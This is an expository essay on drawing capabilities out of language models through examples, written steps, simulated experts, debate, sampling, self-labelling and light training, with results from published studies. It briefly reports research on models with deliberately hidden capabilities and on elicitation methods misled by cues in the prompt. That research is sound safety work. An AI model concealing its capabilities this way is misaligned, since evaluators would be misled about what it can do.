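Besides framing, a prompter can show a model worked examples, have it write out intermediate steps, stage a discussion between simulated experts, or draw many answers and select one. Of these, writing out steps helps most in combining separate pieces of knowledge. Examples often help a base model mainly by showing it which task to do, and debates between simulated experts have rarely beaten a simple majority vote over answers sampled with the same compute. Selection can find a good answer that the model rarely gives, but only if the person or program choosing can recognise it.

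### Do examples locate a task or teach one?

A *few-shot prompt* contains several worked examples of a task before the question. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two ways in which examples can help. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it already learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from the examples, so the prompt supplies part of the skill.

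Researchers separate recognition from learning by changing the answers in the examples. When the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, for instance, they can assign the labels at random. The examples still show that the task is to judge reviews, but not which reviews are positive, so any gain must come from recognition. If each correct label is instead replaced by an unrelated symbol, such as 7 for positive and 4 for negative, the model has to learn from the examples what the symbols mean. In the 2023 study, performance with random labels did not improve with larger models or more examples, while performance with symbols did. With the largest model and more than 16 examples, symbols gave better results than random labels.

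In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published tests of Llama 3.1 base models prompted with examples whose labels were random. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models judged whether a proposed answer was true or false, so guessing would be right half the time. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, compared with no examples. On a third set, Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of the accuracy with correct labels.

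Correct labels still helped on GSM8K. Accuracy peaked at about 61% with four randomly labeled examples and reached about 68% with 16 correctly labeled ones. Without examples the model must have scored about 51%, so roughly 10 of the 17 points gained did not require correct labels. The other seven may not all come from task learning, because correct labels also help the model recognize that "true" refers to the arithmetic rather than, say, to how tidy the solution looks.

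On a fourth set, called Gender, the model did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than with no examples. Author inference may explain this, because a reader who sees labels that are right half the time should conclude that their author was guessing, and an ideal predictor would then guess too. Four examples are weak evidence of guessing, but forty would be strong evidence, so random labels should become more harmful as a model gets better at learning from examples.

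Small formatting errors can also make scores without examples too low. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in an earlier study ended with a stray space. A Llama base model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end of the prompt, it continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain. Llama's tokens for words usually include the space before them, so in training text a separate space token mostly comes before a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with randomly labelled examples.

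### Examples that the model labels itself

When nobody knows the right answers, a model can label its own examples. In the procedure that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, the model first labels a set of questions without any examples. The software puts eight of these questions and their labels into a prompt as examples, and the model labels the questions again. Finally, 128 questions with their new labels become the examples in a longer prompt.

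On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to what correct labels achieved. GSM8K needed at least two rounds for much of an improvement, and on Gender one round was enough to match correct labels. Further rounds added a point or two at most. (The tests began as an attempt to explain the success of Internal Coherence Maximization, a more expensive method that the next section describes.)

This can work for the same reason a vote can. Suppose the model labels 60% of statements correctly and its mistakes follow no pattern. The rule that best fits its labels is still to call true statements true, so a model that infers a rule from the examples will apply that one more consistently than before. But if the model labels every popular myth as true, the rule of calling true whatever most people believe fits the labels perfectly, and each round increases the model's confidence in the myths.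 Shrivastava and colleagues warn of this. Their data sets had about as many true as false statements, an objective answer to each question, and no feature more prominent than truth.

They also tried correcting the labels between rounds. For example, two different numerical answers to one problem can't both be right, so the software keeps the label "true" only for the one the model is more confident in. This kind of correction adds a little knowledge from outside the model, and on TruthfulQA it may add too much. There the software uses information about which responses to a question share a label, so one obviously false response can determine the labels of several others.

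For the question about the encryption ban, a prompter could have a base model write opinions on other technical export bans and use these as examples. But if the opinions are all pure legal analysis, they will indicate that the task calls for pure legal analysis.

### Examples for base models and for tuned ones

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions with and without examples. All of the prompts asked for written steps. A model got credit for a question if at least one of 20 attempts was right. The table gives results for the five largest base models on the standard version of GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations.

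| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, with examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 93.0% | 52.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

Examples lowered the scores of four of the eight base models on GSM8K but raised the scores of six on MedCalc by 9 to 20 points. School mathematics problems are so common online that a base model probably recognises one without help. Clinical calculations are less familiar, so some of the gain on MedCalc may come from the examples teaching the model how to do them. The two models that did worse on MedCalc with examples are the smallest Llama and SmolLM. Their reported scores without examples are identical in six of seven categories,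 which may be an error.

Without examples, the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi-K2 scored more than 30 points below their base models on GSM8K. With eight examples, the base models' leads shrank to 3.9 and 2.1 points. But Munjal and colleagues sampled the two kinds of model differently. They made each base model start its answers with different first tokens, chosen from the most probable ones, but sampled the tuned models' answers at random. Twenty answers forced to start differently are more likely to include a right one than 20 similar answers. The comparison therefore shows that base models can write out useful steps without an example to copy, but not that they reason better.

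### Why writing down a step joins knowledge

Suppose a government bans the export of a cipher called Larch, and someone asks which country the banned cipher was first published in. Trade lawyers know that the ban covers Larch, cryptographers know that Larch was first published in Austria, and no author in the training data knows both. If the model has to guess at random among 20 countries, it will be right 5% of the time.

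With a chain of thought, the model can follow a lawyer in writing "The ban covers Larch" and then a cryptographer in writing "Larch was first published in Austria", as in the earlier example of the screenwriter's award. The chance that it reaches the answer this way is

p(link | question) × p(answer | question, link)

If the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.8, the model succeeds 72% of the time.

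But author inference can lower the second step's success rate. After a legal question and a legal first sentence, the text still reads like a lawyer's. Suppose the model assigns only a 20% probability to the next sentence drawing on a cryptographer's knowledge, and otherwise guesses. The second step then succeeds 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20% of the time, and both steps together 18%. That is still more than three times the success rate of answering directly. If the prompter puts the second question into a new prompt without the legal text, the second step returns to 80% and the total to 72%.

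Dividing a task over several prompts thus removes the first specialist's influence on the second step. It also prevents two skills from interfering with each other within one call, as the soft prompts for digit operations did. But someone has to decide how to divide the task, and mistakes accumulate. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Written steps also get around the limits on what a network can look up in a single pass, so they help even when all the facts share one style, as with the invented facts about Russ and his spouse. They probably help in both ways with a question about Larch.

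A chain of thought does little to help a model recall several separate facts. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, a post-trained model, to write a story containing the answers to ten trivia questions from different fields. The model included 77.0% of the answers when it wrote the story directly and 68.5% when it wrote a plan first. On logic puzzles, where each deduction depends on earlier ones, written steps raised its score from 57.7% to 65.8%.

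Base models don't always write useful steps unprompted, but a single opening word can encourage them to. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The base model often began calculating immediately, while a version trained with reinforcement learning always opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained version's 19.3%. Adding the next word, "I", didn't raise it further. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" also failed to reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

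"Alright" contains no mathematics, so the improvement must come from knowledge the base model already had. The word prompts the model to reason because writers who begin this way tend to think a problem through. But the researchers knew which word to use only because they had seen the trained model's answers.

Written steps don't ensure that a model identifies the facts that matter. On the encryption ban, it could write three pages of competent legal reasoning without addressing whether people abroad can already download the cipher.

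### A panel of simulated experts

One way to make a model consider other fields is to have it decide which experts the question needs. Wang and colleagues call their version Solo Performance Prompting. The prompt contains general instructions and two worked examples, and a single model then works in three stages. It first lists useful participants for the task, including an "AI Assistant" who leads. Each participant then offers relevant knowledge. Finally, the leader drafts an answer, the others criticise it, and the leader revises it until everyone is satisfied. For instance, when a trivia question concerned the singer Jay Chou, GPT-4 added a Jay Chou fan to the panel, and the fan named the last song on Chou's second album.

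The table gives GPT-4's scores. In the word game, the model gives a one-word hint and then has to guess the intended words from it. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer once, without personas.

| Method | Story with 5 trivia answers | Story with 10 trivia answers | Word game | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.6% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 57.7% |
| Written steps | 67.1% | 68.5% | 72.7% | 65.8% |
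| Self-refinement | 73.9% | 76.9% | 64.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated experts | 79.9% | 84.7% | 79.0% | 68.3% |

Self-refinement used three times as many calls to the model as the simulated experts did, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. But Wang and colleagues did not compare the simulated experts with a vote among several plain answers. Simulating experts also didn't bring the same benefit to GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B Chat, which are weaker post-trained models.

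The trivia stories come closer than most tests to requiring a rare combination of knowledge, since hardly anyone could answer all ten questions. Each story must include facts from several fields, but no fact changes the meaning of another. The first stage of the method, in which the model lists the experts it needs, may matter more for a question like the one about the ban. That list could include a cryptographer, while cryptography might never come up in a chain of legal reasoning.

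A transcript is the natural format for simulating such a panel with a base model. Most documents have one author, but in the record of a hearing, the next words can come from someone with different knowledge. If the model has just written the name of a cryptographer who is giving evidence, the chance that the next sentence draws on a cryptographer's knowledge should be far higher than 20%. Lawyers at a hearing also ask technical witnesses for the facts that the legal test requires. This advantage would largely disappear if the model treated the transcript as fiction.

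### Debate against a vote

Researchers have studied a related method, debate, much more thoroughly, mostly or entirely on post-trained models. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. With three copies and three rounds, the model writes nine answers per question, so a fair comparison is a majority vote over nine independent answers.

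Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 open models on 100 questions per task. They also tested debates in which each copy had a different persona.

| Task | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
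| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |

Debate was better than a single answer on three of the four tasks, but a vote did as well or better and used less than a third of the tokens. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers. Debates between different models also scored about one point lower than votes among those same models.

Personas made debates worse, and a lack of variety was not the reason, since the researchers had chosen the most dissimilar personas they could find for each model. Three nearly identical personas lowered scores even more, by 4 to 7 points on the three tasks other than arithmetic. However, the personas represented eccentric ways of thinking, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, rather than fields of knowledge, and every copy of the model received one whether or not it suited the question. So although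 the results are good evidence against random role-play, they are only weak evidence that a panel of experts such as a lawyer and a cryptographer wouldn't help.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer an explanation for why debate adds so little. They treat each copy's belief as a count of votes for each answer, and the copy adds one vote for every answer it reads. Suppose five copies each start with three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. After reading all five answers, each copy has on average six votes for the right answer and four for the wrong one, which is still 60%. A single debate may raise or lower a copy's belief in the right answer, but the expected belief doesn't change.

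This assumes that a copy only counts the others' answers and ignores their reasons. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them, so reasons seem to have some influence, but not enough to beat a vote. In tests by Choi and colleagues on seven benchmarks, a vote among five first answers averaged 76.9% for one Qwen model, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate, even though the debate used more computation. That lead came entirely from the arithmetic benchmark; on the other six, both averaged about 73%.

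Most other comparisons also found no advantage for debate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that debate did significantly worse than a vote among the same number of answers, and in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds of debate before the vote lowered accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that models that revised their answers alone did at least as well as debaters on difficult MMLU questions. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested inferring implied attributes. With ten calls to GPT-4o each, debate reached 87.9% and a vote 86.7%.

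Most questions in these benchmarks could be answered by one competent person, so a simulated expert has little chance to add anything the others lack. The benchmarks also hardly reveal that voting loses ideas only one copy produces. If one of nine copies produces the cryptographic objection to the ban, a vote discards it, whereas a debate at least shows it to the other eight.

### Sampling towards the likely answer

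Self-consistency takes a vote among several written solutions. Unlike sampling at a low temperature, it compares only the final answers, so ten different derivations that end in 42 count as ten votes for 42. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that the method raised scores on GSM8K by 17.9 points in its original study. Like low temperature, it works only if the right answer is the most common one.

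Karan and Du's sharpened sampling, introduced earlier, builds an answer in blocks. Their software writes 192 tokens, then revises the text ten times before starting the next block. Each time, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps or rejects the new version. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

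On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, sharpened sampling raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. But an ordinary low temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, more than three-quarters of the gain from sharpening. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared sharpening with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on three other base models, and found that sharpening scored only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on MATH-500. They found no consistent improvement on AIME.

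They also counted how many of the 500 MATH-500 problems Qwen3-4B-Base could solve when given eight attempts at each. It solved 400 with sharpened sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Sharpening had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but had not enabled it to solve new ones. Mild sharpening may help a model solve a few new problems. After Talwar and colleagues trained a post-trained Qwen model to sharpen its answers slightly, it solved more problems than before when given many attempts.

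Probable text can also be bad. Repetition is easy to predict, and sharpened sampling raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Every additional token lowers the probability of a text, which favours short answers. When Talwar and colleagues trained a base model to match the sharpened distribution closely, its answers became far too short to be useful.

### Asking for several different answers

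Getting rare answers requires the opposite approach, moving the model beyond its most likely response. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers with their probabilities. They designed this for post-trained models, which often give much the same answer every time. They attribute this repetition to a systematic preference for familiar text among the people who rate answers for training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) addresses the same problem and includes a prompt stating that the model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

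A base model has not had this training, so ordinary sampling already gives varied answers. A list can still be useful, because people seldom repeat themselves when writing one. If a document begins "Ten grounds on which the export ban could be challenged", the first few will probably be standard legal arguments, but the model then has to produce others. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, compares listing with a variant in which the model gives one answer at a time, with its earlier answers in context. Any probabilities a model writes beside its answers are also generated text, and may not match how often it would give each answer.

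### What a checker or a person adds

Once a model has produced a rare answer, someone or something has to recognise it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers combine both fields correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of these and 5% of the others. Out of 300 answers, it will accept about three good ones and 15 bad ones. For nine out of ten accepted answers to be good, it could accept only one in every 1,000 bad answers. Programs that run code or verify proofs can be this strict, but no program can check a legal opinion as strictly. Having the model check its own answers may help when good reasoning is easier to recognise than to write, but the same weights still produce both the answers and the judgements.

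A person can also guide the model while it is writing. The software shows several possible continuations, the person picks one, and the model continues from there. Picking one of 300 finished answers supplies at most about eight bits of information, since 300 is a little more than 2⁸, whereas picking one of four continuations 20 times supplies up to 40 bits, two for each choice. This is enough to single out one text from about a trillion, so a skilled person could steer a model to an argument it would practically never write unaided.

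| Method | What may come from outside the model |
|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | The kind of question and the form of the answer |
| Examples with correct labels | The right answers, and perhaps a rule for finding them |
| Examples that the model labels | The questions, and any rules that the labels must obey |
| Written steps | Nothing, unless the prompter chooses or demonstrates the steps |
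| Simulated experts | The choice of fields, if the prompter names the experts |
| A vote, sharpened sampling, or a list with probabilities | Nothing about which answer is right |
| A checker or a person who selects | A judgement of which answer or continuation is better |

The prompter's choices of continuation add most when the prompter knows both fields. Someone who understands ciphers and treaties will recognise the promising continuation each time, so the finished opinion may contain a connection that the prompter, not the model, made.

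## How can one tell that a capability was drawn out and not supplied?

An answer graded as correct doesn't show that the model made the connection itself, because the answer may repeat a page in the training data or a hint in the prompt, or may only look correct to the grader. A sound test therefore requires searching for earlier versions of the answer, measuring how much of it the prompt reveals, and distinguishing right answers from plausible wrong ones. It also requires comparing prompting with a small amount of training, because a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad.

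### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuine success shows that a prompt can draw out the capability, but a failure doesn't show that the capability is absent, because a different prompt might still work. Nordby (2025) makes this point about handwritten prompts in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*. In the web address experiment described earlier, someone who tried only 4chan's address would have underestimated the model's accuracy on common-sense questions by at least seven points.

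Sampling more answers to one prompt gives more certainty about that prompt but not about others. If 300 answers include no success, the success rate with that prompt is probably below 1%. Many of the extra answers may also repeat earlier ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a post-trained model, propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates.

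A success needs more checking than a failure. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that guesses will be right half the time. A model that recalls the answer from a memorised page hasn't shown that it can combine the knowledge itself.

### Has someone already written the answer?

Si and colleagues ran the best-known blind comparison of ideas from a model and from experts. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas without knowing their source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, using published papers it had retrieved. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right only half the time.

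One set of AI ideas contained those the model ranked highest, and another contained those one of the researchers picked by hand. The reviewers gave these average scores out of ten.

| Measure | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, model's ranking | AI ideas, researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
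| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three analyses. But the experts were probably not at their best, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in only about the top 43% of their past ideas.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some from AI and some from humans, and had reviewers score the results. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the novelty score of the AI ideas fell by 1.05 points after they were carried out, compared with 0.01 for the human ideas, and the overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63. Carrying out an idea doesn't change whether someone published it earlier, so the fall in novelty suggests that reviewers had partly been responding to how the proposals described the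 ideas.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 research documents written by language models were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of the documents as new proposals, using Si and colleagues' method, and the rest were published examples from earlier studies. The experts found that 24% of the documents copied a method from existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. Including unconfirmed cases raises the figure to 36%. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published.

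One of those two proposed a "resonance graph" to measure a model's uncertainty. An earlier paper had used the same construction and called it a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers judging novelty had not noticed the match. Gupta and Pruthi did not examine human proposals in the same way, so we can't tell whether experts borrow less.

Automatic checks would probably have missed most of these cases. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the copying. A model given both the copy and the original recognised about 89% of the copies. The rate fell to 68.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they had to find the original through an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it received.

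Recognising a source is thus much easier than finding it. A search for exact wording fails once someone has replaced enough words. A search by meaning can also fail, because the relevant idea may be a side remark in a long document about something else. Suppose that 24 out of 100 answers have an unacknowledged source and that a search identifies 68.5% of those answers. If the tester discards them, about eight of the remaining 84 will still have an unacknowledged source. That estimate is optimistic, because each test copy came from a single paper, which makes the source easier to find.

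For a rare combination, the search should look for a source that links the parts. Gupta and Pruthi's scale counts an unacknowledged mixture of two or three earlier works as plagiarism. But an answer about the encryption ban must draw on existing legal and technical knowledge, so finding a separate source for each part doesn't show that the combination was copied. The searcher should look for documents that mention both the algorithm and trade law, since names often stay the same when text is reworded, and a specialist should read each match. Cases that arose after the model's training data were collected make even safer tests, although the general argument may be older than the case.

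### What does the prompt give away?

A prompt can supply information through its wording or through the way someone chose it. The second is easy to overlook because the finished prompt may look harmless. If someone tries 1,000 prompts on ten true-or-false questions and the model only guesses, there is a 62% chance that at least one prompt gets all ten right. Anyone who sees only that prompt and its score would wrongly conclude that it had drawn out hidden knowledge.

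In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho measured how much such tuning matters. They tested nine base models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters on facts such as people's birthplaces. For each kind of fact, they had five worked examples and an average of about 12 prompt wordings to choose from. Earlier studies had often chosen the wording using many more questions with known answers, but Perez and colleagues used only the five examples. In one method, they hid each example in turn and measured how well the model predicted it from the other four.

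Prompt wordings chosen without extra known answers scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best wording. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best, and for most model sizes they beat the average only about 56% of the time. Much of the apparent benefit of a good prompt therefore came from the extra answers people had used to find it. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and reporting results on another, unused set.

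Leaks in the wording require a different check. One option is to show the prompt to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose lawyers with no technical training have to pick the fact that decides the encryption case from a list of eight. With only the bare question, they guess and are right one time in eight. If half of them are right after reading the full prompt, the leak is

log₂(0.50 / 0.125) = 2 bits

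Picking one fact out of eight takes three bits, so on average the prompt has supplied two-thirds of the information the model was supposed to find.

One can also use the same opening for two cases with opposite answers. A model that only follows a hint in the opening will then get one of them wrong. Randomizing the labels in worked examples can be a similar check.

### How much can a little training bring out?

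When a prompt fails, light training can show whether the model already had the capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid capabilities in models and found that fine-tuning revealed them more reliably than prompting did.

But training can also teach. To tell the two apart, Donoway and colleagues use a quantity called *excess description length*:

(sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − (number of examples) × (final loss on new examples)

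Suppose two models start by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, at a loss of one bit per question, and after 100 examples both have a loss of 0.2 bits per question. The first model reaches that level after five examples, so its losses add up to 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.2 = 24 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 100 examples, 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits, leaves 4 bits of information learned in training. The second model improves steadily throughout, so its losses add up to about 60 bits, which leaves 40. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second learned ten times as much information, so the first probably had the capability already. *Bits That Count* reports that, in real models, drawing out a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and that a single example was sometimes enough.

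Limiting the number of parameters that can change also limits how much training can add. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The models had many millions to billions of parameters, so training changed only a tiny fraction of them.

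If each parameter stores 16 bits, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little for a body of law or a course in cryptography, so nearly all the knowledge behind the improvement must have been in the model already. The improvement may also be less impressive than it sounds, since "up to half" is the best case. A base model can lose many points because it doesn't know what form the answer should take, and Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format produces rapid early gains that have little to do with capability.

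A small information budget is weaker evidence that a capability was drawn out when the missing piece is also small. Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts about an algorithm and has to find the one that matters to a tribunal. Pointing to that fact takes only about ten bits, so training 100 parameters could supply the connection that the model failed to make. I would count light training as elicitation of the two fields' knowledge, but not necessarily of the link between them. The training examples should come from other pairs of fields, so that they can teach the habit of combining knowledge without teaching this link.

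Nordby prefers soft prompts, which are trained input vectors, to changes in the weights, since changing the weights may introduce capabilities that no input could have brought out. He measures how far a model is from a behaviour by how many of these vectors it needs to show that behaviour. All three sizes of model he tested on repeating a single token needed few vectors. In a model with 410 million parameters, one vector cut the loss from 19.8 to 0.158. Repeating a string of nine tokens took more vectors, and 64 were enough to bring the loss almost to zero. Soft prompts barely improved ordinary text prediction, which the models had already been trained on extensively.

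Soft prompts, however, can hold much more information than 100 parameters can. If each input vector has 4,096 numbers, a block of 20 vectors has 81,920 adjustable numbers. The block doesn't change the model's weights, but it might supply a treaty rule or a technical fact, as a written prompt can. Soft prompts and restricted training therefore complement each other, because soft prompts leave the weights fixed and restricted training limits how much information the model receives.

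### Who can grade an answer that no person could write?

Some questions are too hard for people to answer, but their answers are easy to check. Programs can check code and proofs, and people can compare forecasts with what later happened. In other cases, the answer is on record even though experts could not work it out. For example, the bloggers in one large collection had stated their gender, so a researcher can grade guesses about it without being good at guessing.

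Human experts can often grade an answer that combines two fields, even when none of them could have written it alone. If the answer combines cryptography and law, a cryptographer can check the technical claim, and a lawyer can check what follows from it if the claim is true. They should first grade separately, because a lawyer who hears that the technical part is brilliant may become less critical of the legal part.

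Expert judgement is unreliable when there is nothing to check it against. When Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best language model judge did even worse, agreeing with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. Such a judge might therefore miss the novelty that makes a rare combination valuable.

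### Letting a model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to avoid human judges altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a base model label a set of statements as true or false and looks for labels that fit together well. It scores a set of labels by

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

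Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label when it is prompted with all the other labelled statements. With four statements, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 if the labels follow a rule it recognises, for a total of about −0.6 bits, whereas it might give each a probability of 0.5 if they follow no rule, for a total of −4 bits. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

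The method rewards predictable labels, but labelling everything "true" is perfectly predictable, so it also penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one problem "true". There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the software searches step by step.

1. It labels a few statements at random, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement, or one that it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
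3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the software tries the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely for larger falls and later in the search.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning.

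Occasionally accepting a worse set of labels helps the search escape from a poor start. The process uses no correct labels, so the final model's knowledge of the task must come mostly from pretraining. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 base models on new questions with each kind of label.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from the method | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
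| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Choosing the better reply to a request (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The reference labels are the correct answers for the first three tasks. For Alpaca, each reference label is one person's judgement, while the test answers came from a vote among four people. A model can therefore beat the Alpaca reference labels by averaging out individual disagreements, without knowing more than people do.

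The blog task is more relevant to superhuman ability. The model was about 20 points more accurate than five human annotators, who were right about 60% of the time. That meets at most the lower of Cunningham's standards, because the annotators may not have been the best people at the task.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. But another Anthropic model graded both assistants, so this comparison still depends on a model's judgement.

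The researchers designed one task to be impossible for the method. They decided that any poem mentioning the sun was better than one that didn't, and asked the model to judge which poems were better. The model did no better than chance, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method finds a concept that stands out to the model, which may not be the one the experimenter has in mind. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account, adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because it needs many examples in one prompt. Full legal opinions would probably be too long.

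### Simpler methods and harder data

Shrivastava and colleagues soon showed that simpler methods, including the rounds of self-labelling described in the previous section, get close to the same results on these tasks. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the base model's first guesses, with the contradictions removed, was almost enough. When much more training data was available, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten more points, while the simpler methods mostly gained nothing.

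They also had trouble reproducing the original results, even though they used the published code and the original researchers confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the software had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would solve the problem, but finding the peak requires the correct answers that the method is supposed to do without. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties.

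The amount of computation is another obstacle. The model must reprocess all the existing labels for every new one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four powerful graphics processors. Rounds of self-labelling took about 40 minutes for 1,000 examples.

On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model was right about 75% of the time with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. Correct labels raised this only to about 78%. The model's advantage over the human annotators is therefore real, but most of it already appeared with an ordinary prompt, which left little for Internal Coherence Maximization to draw out.

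Internal Coherence Maximization has a deeper problem. Like self-labelling, it can settle on a popular myth if the myth is as coherent as the truth. High mutual predictability means that the labels look like the work of one coherent author, but that author could still be wrong.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of problem in Llama 3.1 base models. They tested self-labelling and several methods that use probes, but not Internal Coherence Maximization. In one experiment, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another, the models had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and almost all the methods produced labels that matched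 the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Two further experiments tested other common features of real tasks. When nearly all the training examples were safe computer commands, most methods were poor at detecting malicious ones. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions, the methods' verdicts on the opinions were about as confident as those on the mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people would use such methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

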